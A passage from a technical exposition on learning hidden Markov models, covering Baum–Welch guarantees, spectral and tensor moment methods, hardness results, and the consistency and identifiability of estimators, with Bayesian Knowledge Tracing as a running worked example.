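| α, mastered | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| α, not mastered | 0.480 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| β, mastered | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| β, not mastered | 0.173 | 0.305 | 1 |
| γ, mastered | 0.280 | 0.785 | 0.880 |
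| γ, not mastered | 0.720 | 0.215 | 0.120 |

The probability that the student learned the skill just after question 1 is 0.48 × 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1156, or 0.504. The same calculation for question 2 gives 0.095. The re-estimation needs no other numbers.

| Parameter | Calculation | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | 0.280 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Learning | (0.504 + 0.095) ÷ (0.720 + 0.215) | 0.15 | 0.64 |
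| Guess | (0.215 + 0.120) ÷ (0.720 + 0.215 + 0.120) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Slip | 0.280 ÷ (0.280 + 0.785 + 0.880) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Forgetting stays impossible because a transition with probability zero has an expected count of zero.

With the new parameters, the probability of the three answers rises from 0.12 to 0.30. A second iteration raises it to 0.62, and further iterations bring it close to 1, as the learning probability approaches 1 and the other three parameters approach 0. These values fit the one student perfectly, but the model is useless because it implies that everybody masters the skill after a single question. In practice, the algorithm adds up the expected counts of many students before dividing, so that no single record determines the result.

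For other kinds of observation, only the emission step changes. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (Vinayagasothy, Haddis and colleagues, 2026) fits an HMM to five years of weekly records of which of 3,109 American counties had a fatal gun crime. It re-estimates the initial and transition probabilities exactly as above, but has to fit the emission distribution by numerical optimization because each observation is a pattern across thousands of counties.

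### What holds from any starting point

Leonard Baum and three co-authors proved in 1970 that an iteration never lowers the likelihood. The proof uses a lower bound. Let Q(θ) be the average of log P(states, observations) under new parameters θ, where the average runs over all state histories, weighted by their probability under the current parameters. Then for any θ,

log-likelihood of θ ≥ Q(θ) + a constant

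with equality when θ equals the current parameters. Q is a sum of expected counts, each multiplied by the logarithm of a parameter, and such a sum is largest when each probability equals its share of the counts. The re-estimation therefore picks the θ with the highest lower bound. The likelihood of that θ is at least as high as the bound, and the bound is at least as high as the old likelihood.

The likelihood never falls, but it can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. In 1983, C. F. Jeff Wu showed that, under regularity conditions, the iterates of the wider family of expectation–maximization (EM) algorithms approach a stationary point. At a stationary point, a tiny change to any parameter leaves the likelihood the same to a first approximation. The best parameters are a stationary point, but so are local optima and some points that are not optima.

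For example, suppose someone runs the algorithm on the student's three answers, starting with a learning probability of 0 and leaving the other values as they were. The expected number of learning events is then zero, so the learning probability stays at 0. After one iteration the guess probability is 2/3 and the slip probability is 1/3, so the model gives a correct answer a probability of 2/3 whether or not the student has the skill. Further iterations leave the parameters unchanged, with a likelihood of 4/27, or about 0.15, although other parameters would give a likelihood of 1.

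Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2015), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm*, call the classical guarantee relatively weak. The algorithm converges to the maximum likelihood estimator if it starts close enough, but the classical theory doesn't specify how close. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. For BKT, an auditor can also check whether the fit missed a much better region by computing the likelihood over a coarse grid. Varying each of the four parameters in steps of 0.05 gives only 21⁴ = 194,481 points. Such a search is infeasible for an HMM with ten states, whose transition matrix alone has 90 free probabilities.

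### A guarantee from a good starting point

Yang and colleagues ask whether the iterates come close to the parameters that generated the data, rather than whether they reach the maximum likelihood estimator. This helps because the likelihood of a finite dataset may have many local optima. If all the optima in a wide region lie close to the true parameters, it matters little which one the algorithm finds.

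Their analysis begins with the ideal case of unlimited data. There the function Q has to satisfy two conditions in a region around the true parameters. It has to curve downwards at a rate of at least λ, so that it has a clear peak. And an error in the current parameters may change the slope of Q by at most L times the size of that error. If κ = L ÷ λ is less than 1, then each iteration reduces the distance to the true parameters to at most κ times what it was, apart from an approximation error that the analysis can make as small as it likes. For real, finite data they prove that, with high probability,

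distance after t iterations ≤ κᵗ × starting distance + residual error

The iterates quickly reach a small ball around the true parameters and may settle anywhere inside it. The remaining error depends on the amount of data, not on the number of iterations.

The theorem also requires the hidden chain to start in its long-run distribution and to be reversible, which means that moves from i to j are as frequent in the long run as moves from j to i. Every transition probability must be within a fixed factor of the long-run probability of the state it leads to. The theorem covers many HMMs, but BKT, the one that tutors use, breaks these conditions because its students never forget and all of them eventually master the skill.

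Yang and colleagues work out one case in full. There are two hidden states, and the process stays in its present state with probability ζ. In one state the observations scatter around a point μ in d dimensions and in the other around −μ, both with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. For this model the update of μ is simple:

new μ = the average of (2pₜ − 1) × oₜ over all steps

where pₜ is the smoothed probability of the first state at step t. An observation that surely came from the first state counts in full, one that surely came from the second counts with its sign reversed, and a doubtful one counts for little.

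The guarantee for this model requires that the separation η (the length of μ divided by σ) exceed some constant, that ζ stay away from 0 and 1, and that the starting value lie within a quarter of μ's length from μ. For example, if the true centres are 2 and −2, the starting value must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Under these conditions, the factor κ is proportional to η²(η² + 1)e^(−cη²), where c is a constant, so convergence becomes very fast as the two states move apart. With n observations, about log n iterations reduce the error to the order of √(d log⁶n ÷ n). No method can do better than the order of √(d ÷ n).

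The starting region could not be much larger, because convergence cannot be guaranteed from μ = 0. If the algorithm starts there, the two states look identical, every pₜ is one half, and the update returns 0 again.

The result is a real advance on the classical one, but a practitioner can't use it to check whether a given fit has succeeded, because the starting region is centred on the true parameters, which nobody knows, and the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. At n = 10,000, the logarithms also multiply the best possible error by about 780. The theorem does explain why the algorithm tends to work when the states produce clearly different observations and the starting values are sensible. A specialist who can guess roughly what each state looks like is well placed to supply such values.

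### Prediction without recovering the states

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, avoid the starting point altogether. Their method has no iterations that could get stuck. It uses the frequencies of single observations, of pairs and of triples, all of which anyone can count directly in the data:

1. From many independent sequences, estimate P₁, the frequency of each first observation; P₂₁, a table of the frequencies of each pair of first and second observations; and, for each possible observation x, P₃ₓ₁, a table of the first and third observations in the sequences whose second observation was x.
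2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the pair table. This standard matrix calculation finds the directions in which the table varies most. Keep the K strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U, and treat the rest as noise.
3. For each observation x, compute the operator Bₓ = (UᵀP₃ₓ₁)(UᵀP₂₁)⁺, where ⁺ stands for a generalized inverse. Compute also a starting vector b₁ = UᵀP₁ and a vector b∞ that turns the final result into a probability.
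4. Predict the probability of any sequence as b∞ᵀ × B for the last observation × … × B for the first × b₁.

The HMM's own operator Aₓ multiplies the belief in each state by the probability of observing x in that state, then applies the transition matrix. Hsu and colleagues show that Bₓ = (UᵀO) Aₓ (UᵀO)⁻¹, where O is the matrix of emission probabilities. When we multiply several B's together, the adjacent (UᵀO)⁻¹ and (UᵀO) factors cancel, so the predictions are correct without our computing O or the transition matrix.

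In the student example there are two states and two possible answers, so U can be the identity matrix. The starting vector is then (0.48, 0.52), the probabilities of a right and a wrong first answer. The operator for a wrong answer is

| | From "right" | From "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| To "right" | 0.068 | 0.288 |
| To "wrong" | −0.068 | 0.712 |

Multiplying the starting vector by this table gives (0.182, 0.338), and dividing by the sum gives (0.35, 0.65). The chance that the second answer is right is therefore 0.35, which matches BKT's result. But BKT calculated it from a 0.22 probability of mastery, which this calculation never uses. The table contains a negative number, so its entries cannot be probabilities, and a teacher has nothing to compare them with. With more possible answers, U is no longer the identity, and the vector can no longer be read as a forecast.

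The vector is a linear transformation of the belief state, so Hsu and colleagues say that it can help to interpret the hidden state. But undoing the transformation requires the emission matrix, which the method avoids estimating. The network that stores the sum and the difference of two skills presents a similar problem. Sampling error can also push the predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1.

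In exchange, the method has a guarantee that requires no starting values. The guarantee holds under a rank condition, which requires every state to have a positive initial probability and the transition and emission matrices to both have rank K. For the emission matrix, this rules out a state whose output distribution is a mixture of those of other states. BKT meets the condition unless learning is certain or the guess and slip probabilities add up to exactly 1, which would make a right answer equally likely in both states. BKT data also suit the method, since each student provides an independent sequence.

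Under this condition, let σ_O and σ_P be the smallest of the K leading singular values of the emission matrix and of the pair table. Both approach zero as the states become harder to tell apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors in the predicted probabilities of all sequences of length t add up to at most ε if the number of sampled sequences is at least

C × (t² ÷ ε²) × [K ÷ (σ_O² σ_P⁴) + K n₀ ÷ (σ_O² σ_P²)] × log(1/δ)

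where C is an unspecified constant and n₀ is the number of observation types that make up nearly all of the data. Because n₀ replaces the full number of types, the bound can stay moderate for text, where a few words account for most of what people write.

For the student parameters, with t = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7.7 million students times C. This is no use for planning a study, because a few thousand students would be enough to estimate the frequencies of the eight possible three-answer sequences directly. The formula is more useful for showing what makes the model hard to learn. With a guess probability of 0.5 and a slip probability of 0.3, the requirement would be almost 300,000 times larger.

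A second theorem bounds the error in predicting the next observation from all the earlier ones, and this bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. The theorem also assumes that every transition can occur together with every observation. BKT violates this assumption too, because it doesn't allow forgetting.

Often there is only one long sequence, such as the choices of one animal. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, state an informal version of the theorem for this case. With L possible observations, L at least K, and the same rank and positivity assumptions, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the gap between two distributions) between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next observation is at most ε once the length of the sequence reaches the order of

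1 ÷ (1 − λ₂) × [K²L ÷ (ε⁴ σ_O² σ_P⁴) + KL ÷ (ε² σ_O² σ_P²)] × log(1/δ)

The new factor contains λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which measures how slowly the influence of past states fades. At λ₂ = 0.5 the factor is 2, and at 0.99 it is 100. Estimation requires a longer record when the process rarely changes state, because neighbouring observations repeat much of the same information. In BKT, each student learns a skill at most once, so even an endless record from one student could not determine the learning probability.

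### Getting the named parameters back

The same triples are enough to recover the states themselves. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, treat three consecutive observations as three views of the middle hidden state. Once we know the state at question 2, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are independent.

The table illustrates this with the student example. It gives the probabilities of the answers to questions 1 and 3, first for all students and then together with a right answer to question 2.

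| First answer, third answer | All students | With question 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.371 | 0.312 |
| Right, wrong | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| Wrong, right | 0.225 | 0.116 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.295 | 0.067 |

Each column can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, with the third answer in the rows and the first in the columns. Multiplying the matrix for "question 2 right" by the inverse of the matrix for all students gives a matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.2. These are the probabilities of a right answer with and without the skill, so slip is 0.1 and guess is 0.2. The corresponding eigenvectors, scaled to add up to 1, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.305, 0.695). The second shows that a student who lacks the skill at question 2 answers question 3 correctly with probability 0.305. This must equal learning × 0.9 + (1 − learning) × 0.2, so learning is 0.15. This method recovers the parameters from frequencies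 alone, without a starting point. The teacher still has to name the states, by deciding that the one with 90 per cent right answers is "mastered".

Frequencies estimated from real data are only approximate, so the results are too. Anandkumar and colleagues prove a polynomial bound on the number of sequences needed for a given accuracy, but, other things being equal, the bound grows roughly with the tenth power of the number of states. Hsu and colleagues had considered adding a similar recovery step to their own method but left it out because they believed it was generally unstable.

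Estimation uses triples of observations because pairs don't determine the states. A table of pairs is a matrix, which can usually be split into K simple parts in many ways. A table of triples is a three-way array, or tensor, and under the rank condition it can be split into K parts in only one way, with one part for each state. In *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, Anandkumar and Ge (2012) reduce the estimation to finding the mutually perpendicular parts of a symmetric tensor. They find these parts by power iteration, which applies the tensor to a vector repeatedly until the vector settles on one of them. They also prove that small errors in the tensor cause only small errors in the result.

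The emission matrix cannot have rank K if there are more states than possible observations, as in a model with four skill levels and only right or wrong answers. *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (2017) addresses this by using longer windows of observations. Two answers in a row have four possible combinations, so a window that includes the two answers before the present one and the two after it can be enough to tell four states apart. The window length has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of states.

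The moment methods and Baum–Welch work well together. Yang and colleagues point to an empirical study by Kontorovich and co-authors in which Baum–Welch considerably improved a moment method's estimates when it started from them. This makes sense because Baum–Welch uses the full sequences but needs a good starting point, which the moment method can provide using only short windows and no starting point of its own.

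### Why no method works for every HMM

All these guarantees come with conditions, and hardness results explain why some conditions are unavoidable. Abe and Warmuth (1992), in *On the Computational Complexity of Approximating Distributions by Probabilistic Automata*, study probabilistic automata, which are close relatives of HMMs. They show that learning these models requires a moderate number of examples, which grows linearly with the number of transition probabilities, apart from logarithmic factors. But even with two states, no algorithm can find a nearly optimal model in time polynomial in the number of possible observations unless RP = NP. That would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which few researchers believe.

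This result does not apply to BKT because BKT has only two possible observations. For a model of fixed size, Abe and Warmuth give a polynomial-time training algorithm. The result does not apply to the spectral method either, because Abe and Warmuth require the algorithm to find the best model for any data, whereas Hsu and colleagues assume that the data come from an HMM or something close to one.

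Learning can be hard even when the data do come from an HMM. Mossel and Roch show in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* that the general problem is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, each string of random bits is followed by a bit indicating whether a fixed, secret subset of positions contains an odd number of ones. Some of these final bits are wrong, and the task is to find the subset. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time. An HMM can generate such strings by keeping the running parity in its hidden state. Unless the subset is very small, any three neighbouring observations look like independent coin flips, so the spectral and tensor methods as described could not recover the subset from triples.

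The rank condition excludes these cases. Mossel and Roch give a polynomial-time algorithm for HMMs whose transition matrices have determinants bounded away from zero. Hsu and colleagues note that the rank condition also excludes the hard cases behind a 2002 result by Sebastiaan Terwijn, who showed under cryptographic assumptions that HMMs are hard to learn in general. They argue that the HMMs in such proofs look nothing like those used in practice. That is plausible for a model with a few well-separated states, but less reassuring for a large model with many similar states, where the rank condition may hold with singular values so small that the bounds are useless.

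A different kind of data can also remove the obstacle. In *Learning hidden Markov models using conditional samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) prove that learning becomes efficient when the algorithm can choose a history and request samples of what follows it. A simulator can supply such samples, but a school cannot, because it would have to return a student to the same point repeatedly.

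### What is proved about training neural networks

Most people who fit an HMM use Baum–Welch, so it would be unfair to compare the spectral theorems with the usual way of training neural networks. Like Baum–Welch, gradient descent with small enough steps never increases the training error on a smooth problem, and it approaches a stationary point under regularity conditions. Baum–Welch has the convenience of not needing a step size.

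For very large networks, the theory is in one respect stronger than anything proved for Baum–Welch. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved in 2018 that gradient descent from a random start brings a recurrent network's training error close to zero at a geometric rate, provided the network has enough units for the amount of data, whereas Yang and colleagues' result for Baum–Welch requires a start near the true parameters. However, the network theorem requires far more units than practical networks have, and a low training error does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

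The clear advantage of HMMs is that spectral and tensor methods have theorems relating a finite amount of data to the accuracy of predictions or parameters. No comparable theorem exists for the LSTMs and transformers that people use on student answers or text. Dai and colleagues compare language models with the spectral method, but offer only a conjecture about why the models can predict HMM sequences from examples in their prompt. A theorem about recovering the true parameters would also mean little for a network, because many different settings of its weights give the same predictions.

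The guarantees for HMMs assume that the data come from an HMM, though those for the spectral method weaken gradually as the data depart from this assumption. Hsu and colleagues show that if the true process differs slightly from some suitable HMM, the size of the difference is added to the error in the predicted probabilities. This result does not imply a similar guarantee for the meaning of the states.

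The hardness results, however, also apply to neural networks. Terwijn's result applies to any learned model that must predict the probabilities accurately, whatever its form. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had proved the same kind of result for finite automata in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. They showed that an efficient learner of any form would solve cryptographic problems that have gone unsolved for decades. So if there are HMMs that no efficient algorithm can learn, training a transformer on the same data instead will not help.

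## When more data reveal the true states

Even if a program always found the parameters with the highest likelihood, those parameters could be far from the true ones when there is little data, because chance patterns affect the fit. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, this error vanishes as the data grow. One condition is that no other parameters would produce the same observations. The amount of data needed can be enormous when two states look nearly alike.

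### Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. Leonard Baum and Ted Petrie proved in 1966 that the maximum likelihood estimator of an HMM is consistent when the number of possible observations is finite. Petrie weakened the conditions in 1969. In 1992, Brian Leroux extended the result to observations of any kind, including continuous measurements, for HMMs with a finite number of hidden states.

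Douc, Moulines and colleagues (2011), in *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for general hidden Markov models*, set out the argument that these proofs share:

1. For any parameters θ, the log-likelihood divided by the number of observations settles on a limit H(θ).
2. H is highest at the true parameters, and lower at any θ that implies a different distribution of observations.
3. The θ that maximizes the likelihood of the actual data therefore approaches the θ that maximizes H.

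The second step caused most of the difficulty in general models, and Douc and colleagues found a simpler method for it. To rule out wrong parameters, it is enough to find an event that stays likely under the true parameters as the sequence grows but becomes exponentially unlikely under the wrong ones. For example, if the long-run share of right answers is 60 per cent under the true parameters and 50 per cent under the wrong ones, the event "more than 55 per cent of the answers are right" meets both conditions.

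*Asymptotic normality of the maximum-likelihood estimator for general hidden Markov models* (Bickel, Ritov and Rydén, 1998) lists the conditions behind Leroux's theorem. The hidden process must be able to reach every state from every other, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. The probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters, which must lie in a closed and bounded set. The logarithms of the emission probabilities must have finite averages. No other parameters may produce the same distribution of observations, except those that only rename the states.

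Later work covered a wider range of models. Douc, Moulines and Rydén (2004), in *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimator in autoregressive models*, allowed a continuous range of hidden states and observations that depend on earlier ones. But they required every transition probability to stay above some positive level, which excludes models with impossible transitions. The 2011 theorem removed this requirement. *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator in hidden Markov models with trends* (2021) extends consistency to HMMs whose observations drift over time.

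BKT does not meet Leroux's first condition, because a student who has mastered a skill never leaves that state. But its data come from many students, so the simpler theory of independent samples applies. As the number of students grows, the share with each pattern of answers approaches its true probability. If only one set of parameter values produces those probabilities, the estimates approach those values.

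All these theorems concern the global maximum of the likelihood, which Baum–Welch may not find. They also assume that the data came from the same kind of HMM as the one being fitted.

### How fast the error shrinks

Bickel and colleagues proved that, under further smoothness conditions, the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I⁻¹, where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. They also proved that the curvature at the estimate approaches I, so researchers can calculate standard errors from the data, which consistency alone would not allow.

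For BKT, n is the number of students. If each student answers three questions and has the parameters of the worked example (initial mastery 0.4, learning 0.15, guess 0.2, slip 0.1), the standard errors are about 0.99 ÷ √n for initial mastery, 0.65 ÷ √n for learning, 0.70 ÷ √n for guess and 0.62 ÷ √n for slip. With 1,000 students, a typical 95 per cent confidence interval for learning would run from about 0.11 to 0.19. With four times as many students, it would be half as wide. If mastery were visible, the standard error for initial mastery would be half as large.

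These figures are far more useful for planning a study than the spectral bound, which required millions of students. But they are exact only in the limit as n grows, and the theorem doesn't give the n needed for a good approximation. The approximation also fails when a true parameter lies at the edge of its range. If forgetting is impossible but the modeller estimates its probability anyway, the true value is 0 and the estimate can err only upwards. This problem doesn't arise in BKT, which fixes the probability of forgetting at zero.

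### When the observations determine the parameters

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters, up to renaming the states, produces a given distribution of observations. In a general HMM, we can swap states 1 and 2 in the initial probabilities, the emission distributions and both the rows and columns of the transition matrix without changing the probability of any sequence. An HMM with five states has 120 equivalent versions, one for each ordering of the states.

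This ambiguity is harmless for a single fit, because a specialist names the states by looking at their emission distributions. But anyone comparing two fits has to match their states first and apply the same matching to every part of the model. BKT is an exception because "mastered" is the only state that students cannot leave, which fixes the names. The reversed fit discussed earlier, with a guess probability of 0.9 and a slip probability of 0.8, therefore predicts that students get worse with practice, and exchanging the names would not make it an ordinary BKT model.

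Other failures of identifiability are more serious. Consider an HMM with two states in which the next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the present state. If answers are right with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.3 in the other, every answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same distribution of answers, so no amount of data could distinguish the two models. In most HMMs, the present state affects the next one, and the resulting dependence between neighbouring observations makes it possible to tell such models apart.

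Elizabeth Allman and colleagues turned this idea into a general result in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008). They started from Joseph Kruskal's 1970s theorem about three observations that are independent once the hidden state is known. Each observation has a table with one row per state, and each row lists the probabilities of the possible outcomes in that state. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number m such that any m of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, where K is the number of states, the frequencies of the triples of outcomes determine the parameters up to renaming the states.

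With two states, the ranks have to add up to 6. In an HMM, the three observations can be consecutive, with the middle state as the hidden one. If each observation is "right" or "wrong", each table has rank 2 unless its rows are equal, so the sum is usually exactly 6. In the example with independent answers, the first and third answers carry no information about the middle state, so their tables have equal rows and rank 1, and the sum is only 4.

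Allman and colleagues point out that such failures are exceptional, since parameters chosen at random satisfy the condition with probability 1. A modeller who fixes some parameters can't rely on this result, because all the parameter values the restricted model allows might be exceptions. BKT fixes forgetting at zero, so it needs a separate check. *Designing learning intervention studies* provides identifiability conditions for restricted HMMs that follow changes in a profile of attributes, and discusses their implications for assessment design.

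*The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two results that make no assumption about the shape of the emission distributions. Elisabeth Gassiat and colleagues showed in 2016 that an HMM is identifiable if its transition matrix has full rank and its emission distributions are linearly independent. Grigory Alexandrovich and colleagues showed in the same year that the emission distributions only need to differ from one another if the transition matrix has full rank and the chain is ergodic (it can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle). Only the second result applies to a model with three skill levels that lead to right answers 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, because the middle distribution is the average of the other two.

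### The dispute over Bayesian knowledge tracing

Beck and Chang (2007) argued in *Identifiability* that even large quantities of student answers cannot determine BKT's parameters. They gave three sets of parameters as an example. The "Reading Tutor" set resembles fits from software that listens to children reading aloud. The speech recognizer in such software often accepts a wrong word, which raises the guess probability.

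| | Knowledge | Guess | Reading Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the first answer is right | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.534 |
| Probability that the tenth answer is right | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| Probability that the first two answers are both right | 0.505 | 0.395 | 0.309 |

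The three models predict almost the same share of right answers at every question, yet in the first model most students start with the skill and in the third almost none do. The difference would affect teaching. Beck and Chang put the practice needed for a 95 per cent chance of mastery at 24 questions in the first model and 32 in the third. (The parameters in their table actually give 21 and 29, but the gap is the same.)

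The curves match because the probability of a right answer to question n, averaged over students, is

(1 − slip) − (1 − slip − guess) × (1 − initial mastery) × (1 − learning)ⁿ⁻¹

The average learning curve in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) depends on slip, on learning and on a single product that combines slip, guess and initial mastery. A higher guess probability can therefore offset a lower initial mastery. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains Beck and Chang's example by noting that the average curve has three parameters, while BKT has four.

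However, the average curve doesn't show which answers came from the same student. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) replied that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions, derived from an existing theorem on HMMs. The last row of the table shows why. When nobody can guess, only students with the skill get the first question right, so they usually get the second right too. A right answer predicts the next one less well when guessing is common.

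Doroudi and Brunskill are right about identifiability. If the "Guess" model were true, the first two answers of 100 students would typically be over a billion times more probable under it than under the "Knowledge" model. The eigenvalue calculation in the previous section also recovered all four BKT parameters from the frequencies of three answers. It works whenever some but not all students start with the skill, learning is not certain, and the guess and slip probabilities do not add up to exactly 1.

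Beck and Chang's experiment still shows that fitted parameters can be implausible without any obvious loss of accuracy. They used a year of data from 360 children, who read about 1.95 million words aloud, and fitted a separate BKT model to each of 3,532 words. In one version, they included prior beliefs as imaginary observations. For example, they added nine cases of knowing the word and six of not knowing it to the data for initial mastery. Plenty of real data on a word could outweigh these.

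On data from children not included in the fitting, the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one) was 0.620 with the priors and 0.614 without them. The parameter estimates differed much more. Without the priors, 918 words had a learning probability of 0.002 or less, while no word had one that low with them. The estimated number of encounters a child would need to master the word "Rome" was 5,306 without the priors and 16 with them. How common each word is in English explained 16 per cent of the variation in estimates of initial mastery with the priors, compared with 1 per cent without them.

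Identifiability does not prevent such fits, because it assumes unlimited data generated by the model itself. Many words had little data, and the search may have stopped too early, as it did in a fifth of the simulations by Shchepakin and colleagues. Real children may also learn in ways that BKT does not describe. Doroudi and Brunskill show that this alone can make the best-fitting parameters contradict the ideas behind the model, a problem they call semantic model degeneracy.

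### When two states look nearly alike

Identifiability means that a model that fits the distribution of observations perfectly has the right states. With finite data the fit is only approximate, so the states may be wrong. Pham and colleagues calculate how large the error in the states can be.

They measure the fit with the Hellinger distance h. For two distributions p and q, h² is 1 minus the sum of √(p × q) over all possible observations, with an integral instead of a sum for continuous data. h is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when no observation is possible under both. For the "Knowledge" and "Guess" models in the table, h is about 0.001 for the first answer alone and 0.21 for the first two answers together.

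Pham and colleagues study HMMs in which each state produces observations scattered around its own centre. The noise is normally distributed, the same for all states and known in advance. The data are n independent sequences of fixed length, as when a study follows many patients through the same number of visits. The separation Δ is the smallest distance between two true centres, in units of the noise, capped at 1.

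The result has two parts. The first is that the maximum likelihood estimator fits the observations well, however close the centres are: with high probability, h is at most of the order of 1 ÷ √n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The second part turns this distance into limits on the errors in the states when the fitted model has the right number of them:

error in the centres ≤ C × Δ^−(2s − 2) × h

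error in the state and transition probabilities ≤ C × Δ^−(2s − 1) × h

Here s is the size of the largest cluster of nearby centres, and C does not depend on Δ. In a model with four states, the centres may form two pairs far apart (s = 2) or one group of four (s = 4). The smallest distance between centres can be the same in both cases, but the limits are very different. The table shows the effect of halving the separation.

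| | Bound multiplied by | Data needed to keep the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| Centres, s = 2 | 4 | 16 times |
| Probabilities, s = 2 | 8 | 64 times |
| Centres, s = 4 | 64 | 4,096 times |
| Probabilities, s = 4 | 128 | 16,384 times |

The amount of data grows as the square of the bound because h shrinks as 1 ÷ √n.

An example with two states shows where the powers come from. Let the noise have standard deviation 1, and let the true states have centres at −0.25 and 0.25 and occur equally often. A rival model has centres at −0.5 and 0.125, with the first state occurring 20 per cent of the time. The centres have the same average and variance in both models, so the observations differ mainly in a slight skew. If the process draws each state afresh at every step, h for one observation is about 0.003, and it takes about 100,000 observations to tell the models apart. The skew shrinks with the cube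 of the separation, which gives the power of 3 for the probabilities. The error in the centres shrinks in proportion to the separation, which leaves a power of 2.

Pham and colleagues constructed pairs of this kind and measured how fast the ratio of latent error to Hellinger distance grows as the states move closer together. For three states, reducing the separation from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the ratio for the state probabilities from about 100 to about 60 million. The ratio grew as the inverse of the separation raised to the power 2.99, 4.97 and 6.92 for clusters of two, three and four states, close to the theory's predictions of 3, 5 and 7. Four states in two distant pairs gave a power of 2.99, the same as a single cluster of two.

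These are worst cases, and in all of them the process draws each state afresh. When states persist, neighbouring observations help to tell them apart, so a real HMM may need much less data. In another simulation, Pham and colleagues used two states that usually persisted. They fitted models with Baum–Welch to 16 datasets of each size, and counted a fit as successful if each fitted centre lay within Δ/4 of a different true centre. With 128 sequences of six observations, all 16 fits succeeded when the centres were 1.5 apart, 13 when they were 1 apart, and only two when they were 0.5 apart. At 0.5, it took 8,192 sequences for all 16 to succeed.

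The bounds above weight each error by how often the state occurs, so errors in rare states barely affect them. To bound the error in every row of the transition matrix, Pham and colleagues have to divide by the smallest initial probability. An auditor should therefore trust a state's row less if few sequences start in that state.

### When the model has too many states

If the fitted model has more states than the true one, two of its states may together represent one true state. Suppose the true centre is 0 and the fitted model puts two equally likely states at −ε and ε. The opposite shifts nearly cancel, so h is proportional to ε² instead of ε. The error in the centres is therefore of order √h and shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four. Pham and colleagues confirmed the slower rate by fitting one and then two normal distributions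 to data drawn from a single normal distribution.

Individual transition rows can become impossible to recover, even with unlimited data. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the process has two states, A and B, and moves to either one with probability 0.5 at every step. The fitted model splits A into A₁ and A₂, which have the same emission distribution:

| From | To A₁ | To A₂ | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
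| A₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the sequence starts in A₁ or A₂ with probability 0.25 each, this model gives every sequence of observations exactly its true probability, because A₁ and A₂ always occur equally often and their rows average out to the true row. But a specialist who read the rows would conclude that A₁ always leads back to A and that A₂ always leads to B, although neither pattern exists in the true process.

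The data can determine the total probability of the states that stand for the same true state, and the total flow between such groups. The theory guarantees that these totals approach the true values, though with a worse dependence on separation than when the number of states is right. A simulation with three true states, centred at −2, 0 and 2, shows the difference between totals and single rows. The table gives averages over 24 datasets. In the last column, the error for each row is the sum of the absolute errors in its probabilities.

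| Sequences | States fitted | Hellinger distance | Error in flows between groups | Largest error in a single row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.107 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.138 | 0.255 | 0.441 |
| 128 | 5 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.663 |
| 2,048 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.319 |
| 2,048 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.421 |

With 16 times as much data, the errors in the flows fell to about a quarter of their original size in all three models. But with four or five fitted states, the worst row was still badly wrong.

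In practice nobody knows the true centres, so Pham and colleagues recommend checking whether the states are stable. A modeller can refit the HMM from other starting points and on resampled data, match the states across fits, and see whether the same ones return. If some states keep merging and splitting while the fit stays equally good, interpreting them as a group is safer.

### Choosing the number of states

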